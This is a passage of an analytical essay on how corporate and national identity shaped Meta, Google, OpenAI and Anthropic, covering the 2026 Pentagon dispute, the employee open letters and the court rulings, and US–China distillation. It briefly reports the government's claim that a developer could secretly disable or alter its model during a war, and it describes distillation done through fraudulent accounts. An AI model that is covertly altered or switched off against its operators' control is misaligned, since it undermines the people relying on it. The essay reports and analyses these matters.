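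Meta released the weights of Muse Spark only three days after announcing the closed Wonder models (ETV Bharat, *Meta Unveils New Open-Weight AI Model To Rival Chinese Competition*, 2026). The extra training may have dealt with the safety concerns that Meta had in April. Muse Spark was also no longer Meta's best model by October, so the company gave up less by releasing it. Since outsiders can't see what the safety tests found, the order of the releases is the better evidence, and it suggests that competition mattered a good deal.

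Meta now keeps its strongest models closed and releases the next tier down openly. Google does something similar with its Gemma models, which people have downloaded more than 900 million times, according to Pichai. Meta's open models are larger and more ambitious, but Meta, the "open" company, now differs only in degree from at least one of its "closed" rivals.

### Frimpong's study of ethics suppression

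Google and Meta kept ethics principles, review teams and safety policies throughout these changes. Frimpong's comparison of Google, OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft is an attempt to explain how such structures can survive and have little effect. Ethics suppression differs from ethics washing, in which a company adopts ethical language mainly for show, because the company may be sincere. The study proposes five mechanisms:

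- Reduced escalation capacity: ethics staff can give advice but cannot block or delay a decision.
- Temporal compression: faster development leaves less time for review, which turns into a formality.
- Strategic prioritisation: managers put speed and technical progress first because the market rewards them.
- Organisational fragmentation: engineers, lawyers, policy staff and others share responsibility, so it is unclear who is accountable.
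- Institutional visibility without operational authority: a company publicises its ethics work, but that work has little influence inside.

Frimpong finds fragmentation especially important at Google, and cites the dismissals of Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell, who led its AI ethics research. Google maintains that Gebru resigned. Meta's oversight tended to address problems after a release instead of preventing them. Microsoft had a well-developed review system before the AI boom and had less visible conflict than Google or OpenAI.

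The study relies entirely on public documents and press reports, which one researcher coded alone. Frimpong acknowledges that such material cannot reveal confidential discussions or what companies intended. The choice of cases is a bigger problem, because Frimpong selected companies partly for their documented controversies and strong competition, which leaves no calmer company for comparison. Frimpong also treats Microsoft, where little conflict was visible, as evidence that even mature systems are at risk, so it is hard to imagine a case that would count against the theory.

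Some of the Google evidence also fits the theory poorly. Gebru and Mitchell left in 2020 and 2021, before ChatGPT intensified the race. Frimpong also concludes that none of the four companies openly rejected its principles, but Google publicly removed its weapons pledge and explained why. Suppression means that a rule stays in place but stops mattering, so the term does not describe Google's removal of the pledge.

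The mechanisms are still useful as a checklist. The 2023 merger, for example, was supposed to simplify decisions, which should reduce fragmentation. But it also left fewer separate managers who could object, so whether it strengthened oversight depends on how much authority the remaining reviewers have. Google has not published enough to show whether it did.

### Does a parent's money protect an identity?

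DeepMind seems to have benefited from Google's wealth during its first eight years inside the company. It could keep working on protein folding even in a year when it lost £477 million. OpenAI had no such owner and set up a for-profit arm that same year to pay for its computers.

But Google's ownership also gave DeepMind its parent's rivals. Hassabis was angry about OpenAI in 2015, yet DeepMind remained a separate research laboratory until ChatGPT threatened Google's search business. An independent DeepMind might also have changed course, because ChatGPT damaged its standing as the leading laboratory, but it would have had much less reason to worry about search traffic. One engineer told Nolan that in 2025 Google was so preoccupied with protecting search and beating OpenAI at chat that it neglected coding, where other products were advancing quickly. American carmakers made a similar mistake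 when they watched one another instead of Japanese carmakers. Three engineers blamed the neglect of coding for the delays to Gemini 3.5 Pro, which had missed three release dates by August.

A rich parent company could in principle make a developer more careful, because in the race models a developer that loses less when a rival wins has less reason to cut safety. Micah Hill-Smith, who runs Artificial Analysis, told Nolan that winning on models is "pretty existential" for OpenAI and Anthropic, whereas Google could do well without the best model because it also has chips, cloud computing and popular products. Google's code red suggests that its executives felt less secure than that, at least while they thought search was in danger.

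The parent company's money also did less to keep staff than its size would suggest. Google offered some researchers large bonuses but could not offer shares in a company about to go public, and employees gave this as one reason colleagues left for OpenAI and Anthropic.

Meta's advertising revenue allowed it to change direction quickly. That revenue paid for Llama when Zuckerberg wanted openness and for the new laboratory when he wanted to catch up. In just over a year, he went from hedging about open models to withholding one and then championing them again. No outside investor had the votes to stop him, and developers who had built their products on Llama had no say.

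## The 2026 Pentagon dispute

Google and Meta changed course over several years, which makes it hard to say why. The dispute over military AI in early 2026 unfolded faster, and the developers' responses are easier to compare because the US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, set the same condition for several of them. Anthropic refused and lost its place as a military supplier. OpenAI announced a contract the same day, and Google signed one two months later, although hundreds of employees at both companies had asked their leaders to stand with Anthropic.

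### The demand and Anthropic's two refusals

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's rules for military users allowed offensive cyber operations and foreign intelligence analysis, but had always banned mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons kill without human oversight. Anthropic had only contract terms to rely on, because it could not see how the military used Claude or switch the model off. Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) lists these facts as undisputed.

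In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic that it must allow "all lawful uses" before Claude could go on a new military platform. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two bans. Dario Amodei explained why in emails to Emil Michael, the Pentagon official in charge of research and engineering. He wrote that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous killing, and that nobody had written surveillance law with AI in mind. A more reliable model would resolve only the first objection.

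In January Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause in every contract for AI services. He met Amodei on 24 February and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but said the Pentagon had many other vendors that had never raised them. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If it refused, he would either label it a supply-chain risk and cut it off from the military and its contractors, or use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without the bans. The two threats are hard to reconcile, since the first treats Anthropic as a danger to national security and the second as essential.

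Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. Anthropic argued that removing the limits "would erode the very purpose for which our company was founded", a direct appeal to organisational identity.

About an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth then announced the supply-chain label and told military contractors to end all commercial activity with Anthropic, including work unrelated to the military. He signed the formal designation on 3 March. The next morning Michael emailed Amodei about a draft contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here," but they did not reach a deal.

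### What the companies agreed to

Sam Altman announced OpenAI's contract with the Pentagon on 27 February. According to The Intercept (2026), he wrote that the Pentagon agreed with OpenAI's principles on domestic surveillance and human responsibility for the use of force, and that "we put them into our agreement". The Pentagon appeared to have given OpenAI the terms it had just punished Anthropic for requesting.

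In *Our agreement with the Department of War*, OpenAI claimed that its agreement had more guardrails than any earlier one for classified AI, including Anthropic's. Briefly's *OpenAI shares its contract language and 'red lines'* quotes the company's reasons: it runs the models in the cloud, controls its own "safety stack" (the filters and monitoring around a model) and has security-cleared staff involved. The blogger drew337494, in *Perfectly Transparent*, quotes OpenAI as saying that the contract refers to surveillance and weapons laws "as they exist today", so later changes in the law should not loosen it.

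Google's terms are known mainly through Alex Turner, the researcher who resigned over them.

| | Anthropic's terms | OpenAI's contract | Google's contract |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mass surveillance of Americans | Banned | Banned, with reference to current law | "Should not" wording that Turner calls non-binding |
| Autonomous weapons | Banned | OpenAI's models may not direct them, with reference to current law and policy | The same "should not" wording |
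| High-stakes automated decisions about people | Not one of its two conditions | Banned | Not public |
| Company's control after delivery | None | Cloud deployment, its own filters and cleared staff | No veto, and it must adjust filters when the government asks |
| Who describes the terms | A court, from evidence on both sides | OpenAI | A former employee and the press |

Anthropic's written bans were the strictest because they applied even to lawful uses. If a contract forbids only what is already illegal, a customer that wants "all lawful uses" gives up nothing by signing it. That probably explains how OpenAI and the Pentagon could both say they had got what they wanted. OpenAI may, however, have a better chance of noticing a breach, since Anthropic had no way to check whether anyone followed its rules.

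Outsiders cannot settle the comparison without seeing the full contracts. Transformer's *OpenAI's Pentagon red lines are a mirage* calls OpenAI's claim about surveillance "misleading at best".

OpenAI also said it was acting for the whole industry. It asked the Pentagon to offer the same terms to every AI company and told the government that Anthropic should not carry the supply-chain label, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Inside OpenAI’s Pentagon Deal and the Three Red Lines on Military AI*. A week later Altman gave a broader reason, quoted by Mint: "The government is supposed to be more powerful than private companies." A company can decline a contract without overruling elected officials, who many people would agree should decide how a country defends itself. Amodei had also offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

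### "We Will Not Be Divided"

Before the deadline, employees of Google and OpenAI began signing an open letter called "We Will Not Be Divided". It asked the leaders of both companies to "put aside their differences and stand together" in refusing the Pentagon's demands on surveillance and autonomous killing. The Decoder's *Google Deepmind and OpenAI employees demand Anthropic-style red lines* counted about 225 signatures at first, 175 of them from Google. By 28 February there were 666, according to Mr Branding's *Open Letter from Google and OpenAI Employees Raises Concerns* (2026), which also says the organisers had confirmed that the signers were current employees. On 4 March there were 957. TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter* gave the total as almost a thousand.

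About 290 people therefore signed after OpenAI had announced its contract. By then, at least for OpenAI's staff, the letter had become a protest against the company's decision rather than an attempt to influence it.

The signers argued that the Pentagon was making each company fear that the other would give in. Reece (2026) quotes their main claim: "That strategy only works if none of us know where the others stand." They wanted the letter to provide this information. Axios' *Google, OpenAI workers push for military AI limits* (2026) reports that the letter described the Pentagon as already negotiating with both companies.

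### The argument as a two-company game

A small game with invented numbers shows when the signers' claim is correct. Two companies each choose whether to refuse the Pentagon's terms or sign. If both refuse, the Pentagon has to negotiate and both do well. A company that refuses alone loses its contracts and may face punishment. The payoffs to either company are:

| | The other refuses | The other signs |
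|---|---|---|
| This company refuses | 3 | 0 |
| This company signs | 2 | 1 |

Let p be the probability a company assigns to the other company refusing. Refusing is worth 3p on average, and signing is worth 2p + (1 − p), or p + 1. Refusing is therefore better only when p is above one half.

Suppose both companies would like to refuse, but each thinks there is only a 40% chance that the other will. Refusing then has an expected payoff of 1.2 and signing 1.4, so both sign and get 1 each. If each knew that the other would refuse, both would refuse and get 3 each. In this version the letter is right, because uncertainty about what the other will do is the only thing that stops them from refusing.

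If the company that signs alone also takes over its rival's business, its payoff rises from 2 to 4. Signing is then worth 4p + (1 − p), or 3p + 1, which is always 1 more than refusing. Knowing that the rival will refuse no longer gives the company a reason to refuse too, because the rival's refusal leaves a valuable contract available.

A third supplier can have the same effect, because a joint refusal is worth less if the Pentagon can buy from someone else. If its value in the original table falls from 3 to 1.5, refusing is worth 1.5p and signing is worth p + 1, so signing is better whatever the company believes about its rival. Turner concedes that xAI would have supplied the Pentagon whatever Google did.

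The real sequence of events fits the later versions better. OpenAI did not have to guess about Anthropic, which had refused in public the day before. Hegseth also told Anthropic directly that other vendors had no objections, when the letter's argument implies that he needed to keep the companies ignorant of each other. (He may have been bluffing about how firmly the others would hold to that.)

The game leaves out an important option, signing with weaker limits. OpenAI could tell its staff that it had kept the same principles as Anthropic and tell the Pentagon that it accepted all lawful uses. This made signing much easier to defend than in a game with only two choices.

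A thousand signatures were good evidence of what employees wanted, but the contract depended on what their executives would do. A binding agreement between companies might have helped, although competitors who jointly refuse a customer could face an antitrust case.

### Solidarity among staff and competition for contracts

The letter appealed to a shared identity that clearly mattered to its signers, that of people who build AI and feel responsible for its use. Thirty-eight employees of major AI companies also filed a brief supporting Anthropic's lawsuit in California, and employees of OpenAI and Google did the same in the appeal in Washington. They were backing a competitor against their own government. Among them was Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, who broke with his company's public silence. Turner, also a signer, says he recruited eight of the 18 signers from Google DeepMind.

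The other companies gave up little by supporting Anthropic in court, and doing so protected them as well. If the government could label one American developer a supply-chain risk for refusing a contract term, it could do the same to another. Turner made this point in memos to Google's lawyers. Google stayed out of the case, but Microsoft filed a brief supporting Anthropic. Because a legal precedent would affect every developer, a company could sincerely oppose the designation while still competing with Anthropic for contracts. Microsoft did both, as did OpenAI, which opposed the designation in private advice to the government.

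Altman's agreement with Anthropic on principle achieved little. While Anthropic was still holding out, he told staff that OpenAI wanted a contract with the same limits and hoped to find terms that would suit other companies, according to The Wall Street Journal, as cited by The Decoder. He may well have meant it, but OpenAI did not show solidarity by risking its own contract, since it did not make signing conditional on Anthropic getting those terms.

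In a message to his staff, Amodei called OpenAI's account of the deal "mendacious" and its protections "safety theater", and wrote that Anthropic had kept its limits with integrity. He also suggested that the government disliked Anthropic because the company had not praised Trump as Altman had. After the message leaked, he apologised for its tone and said his views had changed.

The message was an unhelpful way to treat a possible ally, but OpenAI had already announced its deal, so the message cannot have caused the failure to cooperate. OpenAI's decision can also be explained without its earlier feud with Anthropic. Fortune (2026) reports that xAI, Nvidia, Microsoft and Amazon accepted terms similar to Google's, and most of them had no comparable quarrel with Anthropic. Ordinary competition for a large customer and fear of the government would probably have led to the same contracts.

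### Google's contract and Turner's resignation

Turner spent about two months trying to stop Google from signing. He organised a petition asking Dean to fight for limits, and about 250 employees signed it. He also wrote a 25-page proposal that included contract language and a review body, and had experts in military and surveillance law comment on it.

Turner's strategy was to persuade one indispensable person, Dean, rather than a group. He reasoned that Google could break up a group of senior staff by offering a few of them large bonuses, because none of them would know how committed the others were. This is the letter's argument applied within a single company. Dean had signed a pledge in 2018 never to support lethal autonomous weapons, and Turner believed that if Dean threatened to resign, that might be enough.

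Turner had lunch with Dean in March and does not disclose what Dean said about the contract. In April he sent the proposal to Demis Hassabis, who passed it to senior policy staff. Junior staff liked it, but senior staff never gave Turner an assessment. More than 600 employees then signed a letter asking Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, to reject classified work altogether. IBTimes UK's *'Incredibly Ashamed'* reports that the signatories included directors and vice presidents. News of the contract came out on 27 April, and Turner learned of it from a group chat late at night.

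According to Turner, Google argued that it needed to work with democratic governments so that democratic values would prevail, and that it could judge each use by whether the benefits substantially outweighed the harms. Hassabis also preferred a seat at the table to a formal oversight board, which he thought probably would not do the right thing in a crisis. Turner replies that a person at the table faces the same crisis with less transparency and more money at stake, and that Google cannot weigh the harms of uses it will never hear about. The second point is particularly strong because the contract gives Google no veto and classified systems are cut off from Google's own. Google had already dropped its pledge against weapons work in 2025, so it was no longer bound by a specific promise.

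Google kept some limits. Turner notes that an ethics review led the company to stop bidding for a drone contract. The employees' campaign may also have caused delays. The New York Times reported in March that some officials hesitated to rely on Google because its staff had supported Anthropic in court and forced the company out of a military project in 2018.

Turner resigned after Google signed the Pentagon contract. He did not move to a competitor, and he was unemployed when he published his account in July, so money is an unlikely motive. He writes that he would probably have left within a few months even if Google had refused. He knew of only one other person who had left over the deal, a director working on Android security. Dean left Google in August, but no public evidence links his departure to the Pentagon.

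His account is detailed and unusually open about what he got wrong, but it gives only one side. He infers from the contract's lack of binding limits that Dean never threatened to quit. Dean may also have made the threat and Google signed anyway.

Most employees risked very little by signing a letter but could lose their careers by resigning. Two known resignations gave Google's executives almost no reason to turn down the Pentagon.

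### The government's reasons

The government's best argument is that if the military builds Claude into its systems, it has to know that Claude will work when officers need it. Writing for a think tank that supported the government in court, Thayer (2026) argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* that a supplier may criticise the government or decline its business, but creates operational uncertainty if it reserves control over lawful military uses.

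Michael made several more specific claims in his memo justifying the designation, including that Anthropic wanted an "approval role" in military operations. He later explained that, at a December meeting, Anthropic's leaders had said the Pentagon would have to call them for permission to make an exception to a ban. Having to phone a company in the middle of a war would be a bad arrangement, but Anthropic seems to have been offering a way to get exceptions to its own rule, and Lin found no evidence that it had asked to approve operations generally.

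Another complaint was that an Anthropic executive had questioned the use of Claude in a military operation. RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026) says press reports identified the operation as the capture of Venezuela's leader, Nicolás Maduro, in January. The executive made the comment to a software supplier. Before the designation, Amodei told the Pentagon that Anthropic had no objection.

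Michael also wrote that Anthropic could disable or secretly alter Claude during a war. The government later dropped the claim that Anthropic could do this to a model already in use. His memo put much of the blame on Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press", and that criticism became the government's biggest problem in court.

### The two court rulings

Hegseth had made the two designations under different laws, so Anthropic had to sue in two courts. It won in California on 27 August. On 25 September, the D.C. Circuit upheld the second designation by two votes to one in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026).

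| | California district court | Appeals court in Washington |
|---|---|---|
| Whom the law covers | An "adversary" who may sabotage a system | "Any person" who may sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" it |
| Is Anthropic a supply-chain risk? | No | Yes, because it trains Claude to refuse certain tasks |
| Why did the government act? | To punish Anthropic for criticising it in public | Because Anthropic refused an essential contract term |
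| Did Anthropic get a fair chance to respond? | No | Yes |
| Result | The government may not enforce the designation or the wider ban | The Pentagon may exclude Claude from its own and its contractors' defence work |

The courts could disagree about the label because the laws differ. The National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains that the appeals court considered what a supplier does to its product, not why. According to RedState, the majority even accepted that Anthropic had acted with "noble intentions".

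The courts' views of the government's motive are harder to reconcile. Lin relied heavily on timing. Anthropic had kept the same two bans for two years while the Pentagon praised Claude and gave the company a top-secret clearance, and Hegseth threatened the company only after the argument became public. She also thought Michael's "very close" email made little sense if he considered Anthropic a threat. The appeals court answered that Anthropic's refusal alone was reason enough to exclude it.

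Lin's account fits the measures of 27 February better, because a refused contract term explains why the Pentagon would stop buying Claude but not why Hegseth would forbid a contractor from using it for unrelated civilian work. The appeals court was judging a narrower exclusion, which is easier to defend.

The appeals court's reasoning could apply to any developer that trains a model to refuse requests, including those that signed. OpenAI, for example, advertises full control over its safety stack. The National Law Review warns that the government could use the law against other American suppliers whose restrictions conflict with what it wants. Anthropic makes a similar argument in its 13 October petition for a rehearing by the full court. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) quotes it as saying that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually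 unchecked power" over contractors.

On 18 November the government asked the D.C. Circuit to deny Anthropic's petition for rehearing (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). The petition was still pending on 20 November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expected the full court to take the case because, in three major cases since 2018, it had reversed panel rulings that favoured the executive. Anthropic's exclusion from defence work remains in force until the court acts.

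### What Anthropic lost and gained

The Pentagon agreement was a small part of Anthropic's business. If Anthropic had received the full $200 million evenly over two years, that would have been $100 million a year, or about 0.2% of the annual revenue rate reported in May.

The threatened loss was much larger, with Anthropic telling the California court that the full set of measures could cut its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars". More than 100 business customers contacted Anthropic with doubts, and one partner with a multi-million-dollar contract switched to a competitor's model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration. The California court blocked the widest measures on 26 March, before their full effect was clear. Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude* reports that Anthropic still claims to have lost billions in business. No court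 has checked that figure, and Anthropic has an interest in a high one.

The government also continued to need Anthropic. The Pentagon used Claude to support operations in the Iran war after the talks collapsed, according to a CNBC report cited in Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). In April, other agencies began working with Anthropic on Mythos, a model especially good at finding security flaws. By November, Michael said the Pentagon was not using Claude for "war activities".

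Anthropic still attracted investors. It listed its shares on 19 November and raised $81.3 billion, the most any company has raised in a stock market listing. The shares closed 17% above the offer price on the first day but lost most of that gain before trading opened the next morning, when Michael repeated on television that Anthropic was a supply-chain risk. His remarks cannot account for the whole fall, because the shares had already been falling the previous afternoon.

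Anthropic's revenue was rising quickly before the dispute, largely because of its programming tools, so its growth should not be treated as a reward for its refusal. The refusal suited a company that presents itself as the healthy alternative to its competitors, and some customers may have chosen Claude because of it. But when Amodei refused, he faced a specific threat to billions of dollars of revenue and had only a vague prospect of goodwill. A court with access to the government's emails has also confirmed the main events. The refusal is therefore unusually strong evidence that Anthropic's identity constrains its actions, though only on two points, since the company had agreed to most of what the Pentagon wanted.

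The effect on recruitment is unclear. Two prominent researchers left Google DeepMind in one week in June; one joined Anthropic and the other joined OpenAI, which had signed. Turner, who resigned over the issue and thinks ethics won at Anthropic, did not join Anthropic.

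## American and Chinese developers: the effect of national identity

Anthropic spent much of 2026 in court against the US government, but the two mostly agree about China. Both want American developers to stay ahead of Chinese ones, as does OpenAI. A common opponent can also lead rivals to cooperate. In April 2026, Bloomberg reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were exchanging information about Chinese competitors. A shared national identity might explain this cooperation, but so might commercial interest, since all three companies believed that the same competitors were taking their customers.

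### How American companies became national champions

The idea of an AI race with China took hold in the United States in 2017, when China's State Council published a plan to become a world leader in AI by 2030. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes how technology companies began to use the idea. In 2016, Mark Zuckerberg jogged around Tiananmen Square to court the Chinese government. Two years later, after a scandal over Facebook users' data, he warned senators that restricting work on technologies such as facial recognition would make American companies fall behind Chinese ones.

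OpenAI also used the argument early. In 2017, according to a New Yorker report cited by Transformer, Sam Altman told American intelligence officials that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars in government funding to keep up. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch. The disputed plan to sell AGI to governments, reportedly including China's, dates from the same year.

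In March 2025 OpenAI's vice president of global affairs sent the White House the company's proposals for a national AI plan (Lehane, 2025). Two months earlier the Chinese company DeepSeek had released R1, a cheap reasoning model that alarmed American investors. MLex's *OpenAI calls for US to ban AI models produced by China* (2025) quotes OpenAI as saying that R1 showed the American lead was "not wide" and that American-led AI should prevail over AI led by the Chinese Communist Party. By Transformer's count, OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times and in every proposal, including those for faster construction of data centres and looser copyright limits on training data. In a second submission that October, OpenAI (2025) tied the national lead to chips, data, talent and energy.

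OpenAI would want cheap power and free training data even if China had no AI industry. It also sacrificed nothing by making the submissions, so they are weak evidence that national identity constrains the company.

In September 2025, Anthropic stopped serving companies that are more than half Chinese-owned, wherever they operate. It already barred customers in China, but Chinese groups could get around this through foreign subsidiaries. Dario Amodei later said that cutting off firms linked to the Chinese Communist Party had cost Anthropic several hundred million dollars in revenue. That is a large sacrifice if the figure is right, though the ban also made it harder for competitors to study and copy Claude.

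### Chinese developers in their own words

In a rare interview, given to the Chinese business publication 36Kr in July 2024, DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, talked more about China's habit of following America than about beating it. He said that the real gap between the two countries was between originality and imitation, and that China should become a contributor instead of a free rider. Like American developers, Liang defined his company by comparing it with others, but he compared it mostly with other Chinese technology companies, which he thought had left invention to foreigners.

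Liang explained open release in similar terms, arguing that a closed model gives only a temporary advantage and that engineers take pride in seeing others build on their work. He described open source as more cultural than commercial. But it also attracts good staff, which was one reason OpenAI's founders gave each other for sharing their science. IT Brief New Zealand reports that Liang also said DeepSeek's problem was bans on advanced chips, never money.

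Other Chinese developers have different aims. In September 2025 Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, said AGI was only a starting point and superintelligence was the ultimate goal. Zhu Songchun, who leads an AGI institute in Beijing, doubts that making language models larger will produce AGI, and thinks AGI must be able to act in the physical world.

OpenAI told the White House that DeepSeek was state-subsidised and state-controlled. The public record is more mixed, because Liang started the company with hedge fund money and China's leaders seem to have taken an interest mainly after it succeeded. Xi Jinping included him in a meeting with business leaders a month after R1 came out. OpenAI's other concern, that the government could force DeepSeek to manipulate its models, is more convincing because it applies to any company under Chinese law, whatever its founder believes.

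AI governance researchers Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and Kristy Loke argue in The Wire China that Beijing mainly wants to spread AI through the economy. They expect it to keep supporting open models because developers around the world build on them, which brings China influence and goodwill. However, those models often censor sensitive political topics. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper on competition with China, claims that Chinese developers have begun keeping their best models closed. If so, they may be becoming less open as their models become more valuable, as Meta did.

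### The alliance against distillation

To distil a rival's model, a developer sends it a huge number of questions and trains its own model to give similar answers. Companies often do this with their own models to make cheaper versions, but the leading American developers forbid competitors from distilling theirs. According to Anthropic, Chinese developers get around the ban by opening thousands of fraudulent accounts.

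Hindustan Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google unite to combat AI model copying in China* carries the Bloomberg report. The three companies were using the Frontier Model Forum, an industry non-profit, to help one another detect distillation, identify who was responsible and stop it. Cybersecurity companies routinely share information about attacks in the same way. The report relied mostly on unnamed sources, but OpenAI confirmed it was taking part. Google, Anthropic and the forum declined to comment.

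Two months earlier, Anthropic had accused DeepSeek and two other Chinese developers, Moonshot and MiniMax, of distilling Claude. OpenAI had told a congressional committee that DeepSeek was trying to "free-ride" on American work. An unnamed person said US officials estimated that distillation cost American developers billions of dollars in profit a year. None of the three companies had shown how much of China's progress depends on distillation, the figure that matters most for their argument.

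### Shared identity or shared commercial interest?

Shared national identity seems a plausible reason for OpenAI and Anthropic to cooperate, because they were doing so about two months after the Super Bowl commercials and only weeks after Amodei called OpenAI "mendacious". The companies also describe distillation as a threat to national security, since a copied model may lack the safeguards that stop the original from helping someone make a pathogen. In May, Anthropic asked for measures to help "peer American labs" share more.

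But the three companies have a strong commercial motive. They sell access to closed models, and Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* puts the performance of a recent group of Chinese models within a few percent of the American leaders at about a tenth of the price. City AM's *US AI firms team up to avoid another Deepseek moment* treats the alliance as an attempt to protect American companies' pricing power.

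Each company also has a selfish reason to improve its rivals' defences. If Anthropic and Google block every attempt at distillation but OpenAI blocks none, a Chinese developer can still learn from OpenAI's models and sell a cheap model that competes with all three companies. OpenAI and Anthropic therefore didn't need to trust or like each other to work together against distillation. With the Pentagon contract, by contrast, a company that signed could gain business from one that refused.

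Comparing Nvidia with Anthropic helps separate the effect of national identity from that of commercial interest. Both companies are American, but Nvidia sells chips, including to China, while Anthropic buys chips and competes with Chinese developers. Transformer quotes Nvidia as calling export controls on chips "misguided" and saying that America wins by sharing its technology with the world. Anthropic wants tighter controls. Both companies appeal to the national interest, but each supports the policy that suits its business.

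Commercial interest is probably enough to explain the alliance, though Anthropic's ban on Chinese-owned customers is the best evidence that something else matters too. National identity may also have made the cooperation easier to defend. Competitors that share information about customers risk an antitrust case, and Bloomberg's sources said this fear was limiting what the companies shared. The Trump administration had already signalled that it was open to such sharing when the aim was to counter foreign distillers. The three companies have not said whether they also warn one another about American startups that distil their models.

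### Chinese replies and American borrowing

In material published with its 2025 Nature article on R1, DeepSeek denied deliberately training on OpenAI's outputs, but said that some of the web pages it had collected contained answers written by OpenAI's models. This is plausible because such text is common online, but outsiders cannot easily check the claim. The accusation of copying must be especially unwelcome at DeepSeek, whose founder wanted to show that China could do more than imitate.

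The Chinese government has been more combative. *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (Martindale, 2026) reports that in September the government warned of "countermeasures" if the United States tried to constrain Chinese models. According to Asia Times (2026), Chinese commentators agree that tighter controls will only push the country's companies towards self-sufficiency. But opinion in China is not uniform. Anthropic points to an article in a state-owned outlet that called distillation the "back door" that Chinese developers depend on.

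American companies also borrow from Chinese developers. Hsiao (2026), in *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models*, reports that prominent American developers now build products on Chinese open models. Airbnb and Pinterest have tried them too, partly because they cost less to run. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke add that Chinese releases influenced OpenAI's decisions about open models.

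This borrowing differs from distillation because Chinese developers publish their weights for others to use, whereas a company that distils Claude through false accounts breaks the terms it agreed to. Still, the borrowing weakens the claim that ideas flow only from America to China. OpenAI also undercut its own complaint in a March 2025 submission to the government. It accused DeepSeek of "intellectual property theft", as the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN (2025) reported, but also asked the government to let AI companies train on copyrighted work under the doctrine of fair use.

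### Researchers with ties to both countries

When a company presents itself as American, it may feel closer to its American rivals and further from some of its own staff. Yao Shunyu, a Chinese physicist turned AI researcher, left Anthropic for Google DeepMind in September 2025, the month Anthropic banned Chinese-owned customers. (Another researcher with the same name moved from OpenAI to the Chinese company Tencent around then.) Yao wrote on his website that Anthropic's statements against China, including its description of the country as an adversary, made up about 40% of his reason for leaving. He thought most of his colleagues would disagree with those statements too.

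Yao went to a company whose leaders had also written that democracies should lead in AI, so the strength of Anthropic's language seems to have mattered more to him than its basic position. This is only one case, and he gave few details about the other 60%. Anthropic now distinguishes the Chinese people from the CCP and says it "deeply respects" them, but this may not reassure a researcher whose family lives under the government that Anthropic calls a threat.

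Chinese researchers also face pressure from within China. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) cites a Reuters report that China had told its AI leaders to avoid travelling to the United States because of security concerns. Some DeepSeek staff also reportedly had to hand in their passports. Researchers who meet at conferences can form a professional identity that crosses borders. Travel restrictions make that harder and reduce the chance that a safety researcher in Beijing has a contact in San Francisco.

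### Does talk of a race create one?

In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018), Stephen Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh argued that describing AI development as a race could do harm even if nobody was racing, because it discourages careful discussion and makes other people look like enemies. It could also start a real race, in which competitors would cut corners on safety and might end up in conflict. In *AGI*, a talk the following year, Ó hÉigeartaigh (2019) acknowledged competition for researchers, between businesses and between national strategies, and noted that it can drive innovation.

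By 2025 Ó hÉigeartaigh was making the stronger claim that the story of a US–China race for global dominance began as a fiction and largely remains one, because a race needs at least two competitors who are trying to win. In his view, Western companies and investors promote the story and often profit from it, while the actual race to AGI is mostly between American companies. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* quotes him at length.

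Chinese policy gives him some support. Transformer reports that the AI+ Initiative, China's main plan for using AI across its economy, does not mention AGI. The five-year plan published in March 2026 says only that China will "explore development paths" towards it. The government has also not gathered the country's computing power into one project, as a state-led attempt to build AGI would probably require. (Ó hÉigeartaigh worked with Transformer's writer on the paper behind this article, so it is not independent confirmation of his view.)

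Chinese developers' low spending is weak evidence that they are less interested in building AGI, because export controls limit the chips they can buy. Their spending therefore doesn't show how much they would like to spend. Zhipu, a leading Chinese developer, had raised about $2 billion, far less than Microsoft alone had put into OpenAI. But the founders of DeepSeek and the head of Alibaba have said that they want to build AGI.

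Some people who think the contest is real also dislike the word "race". Anthropic writes that it wrongly suggests a finish line, and expects a continuing struggle over who has the best models, who uses them most and who sells them to the rest of the world. The legal scholars writing in Lawfare make the same point about the finish line, although they oppose the policies that race language is used to promote. The historian Ferguson (2026) sees two barely controlled races, one between a handful of companies and the other between two superpowers.

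Anthropic's case does not depend on whether the Chinese government is trying to build AGI. If a Chinese company built a model that was very good at finding security flaws, the government could use it for hacking either way. Anthropic also says that the Chinese military already uses DeepSeek's models to coordinate swarms of unmanned vehicles. Ó hÉigeartaigh seems to be right that there is little sign that the Chinese state is racing to build AGI, but Anthropic is right that a government can benefit from a technology without racing to develop it.

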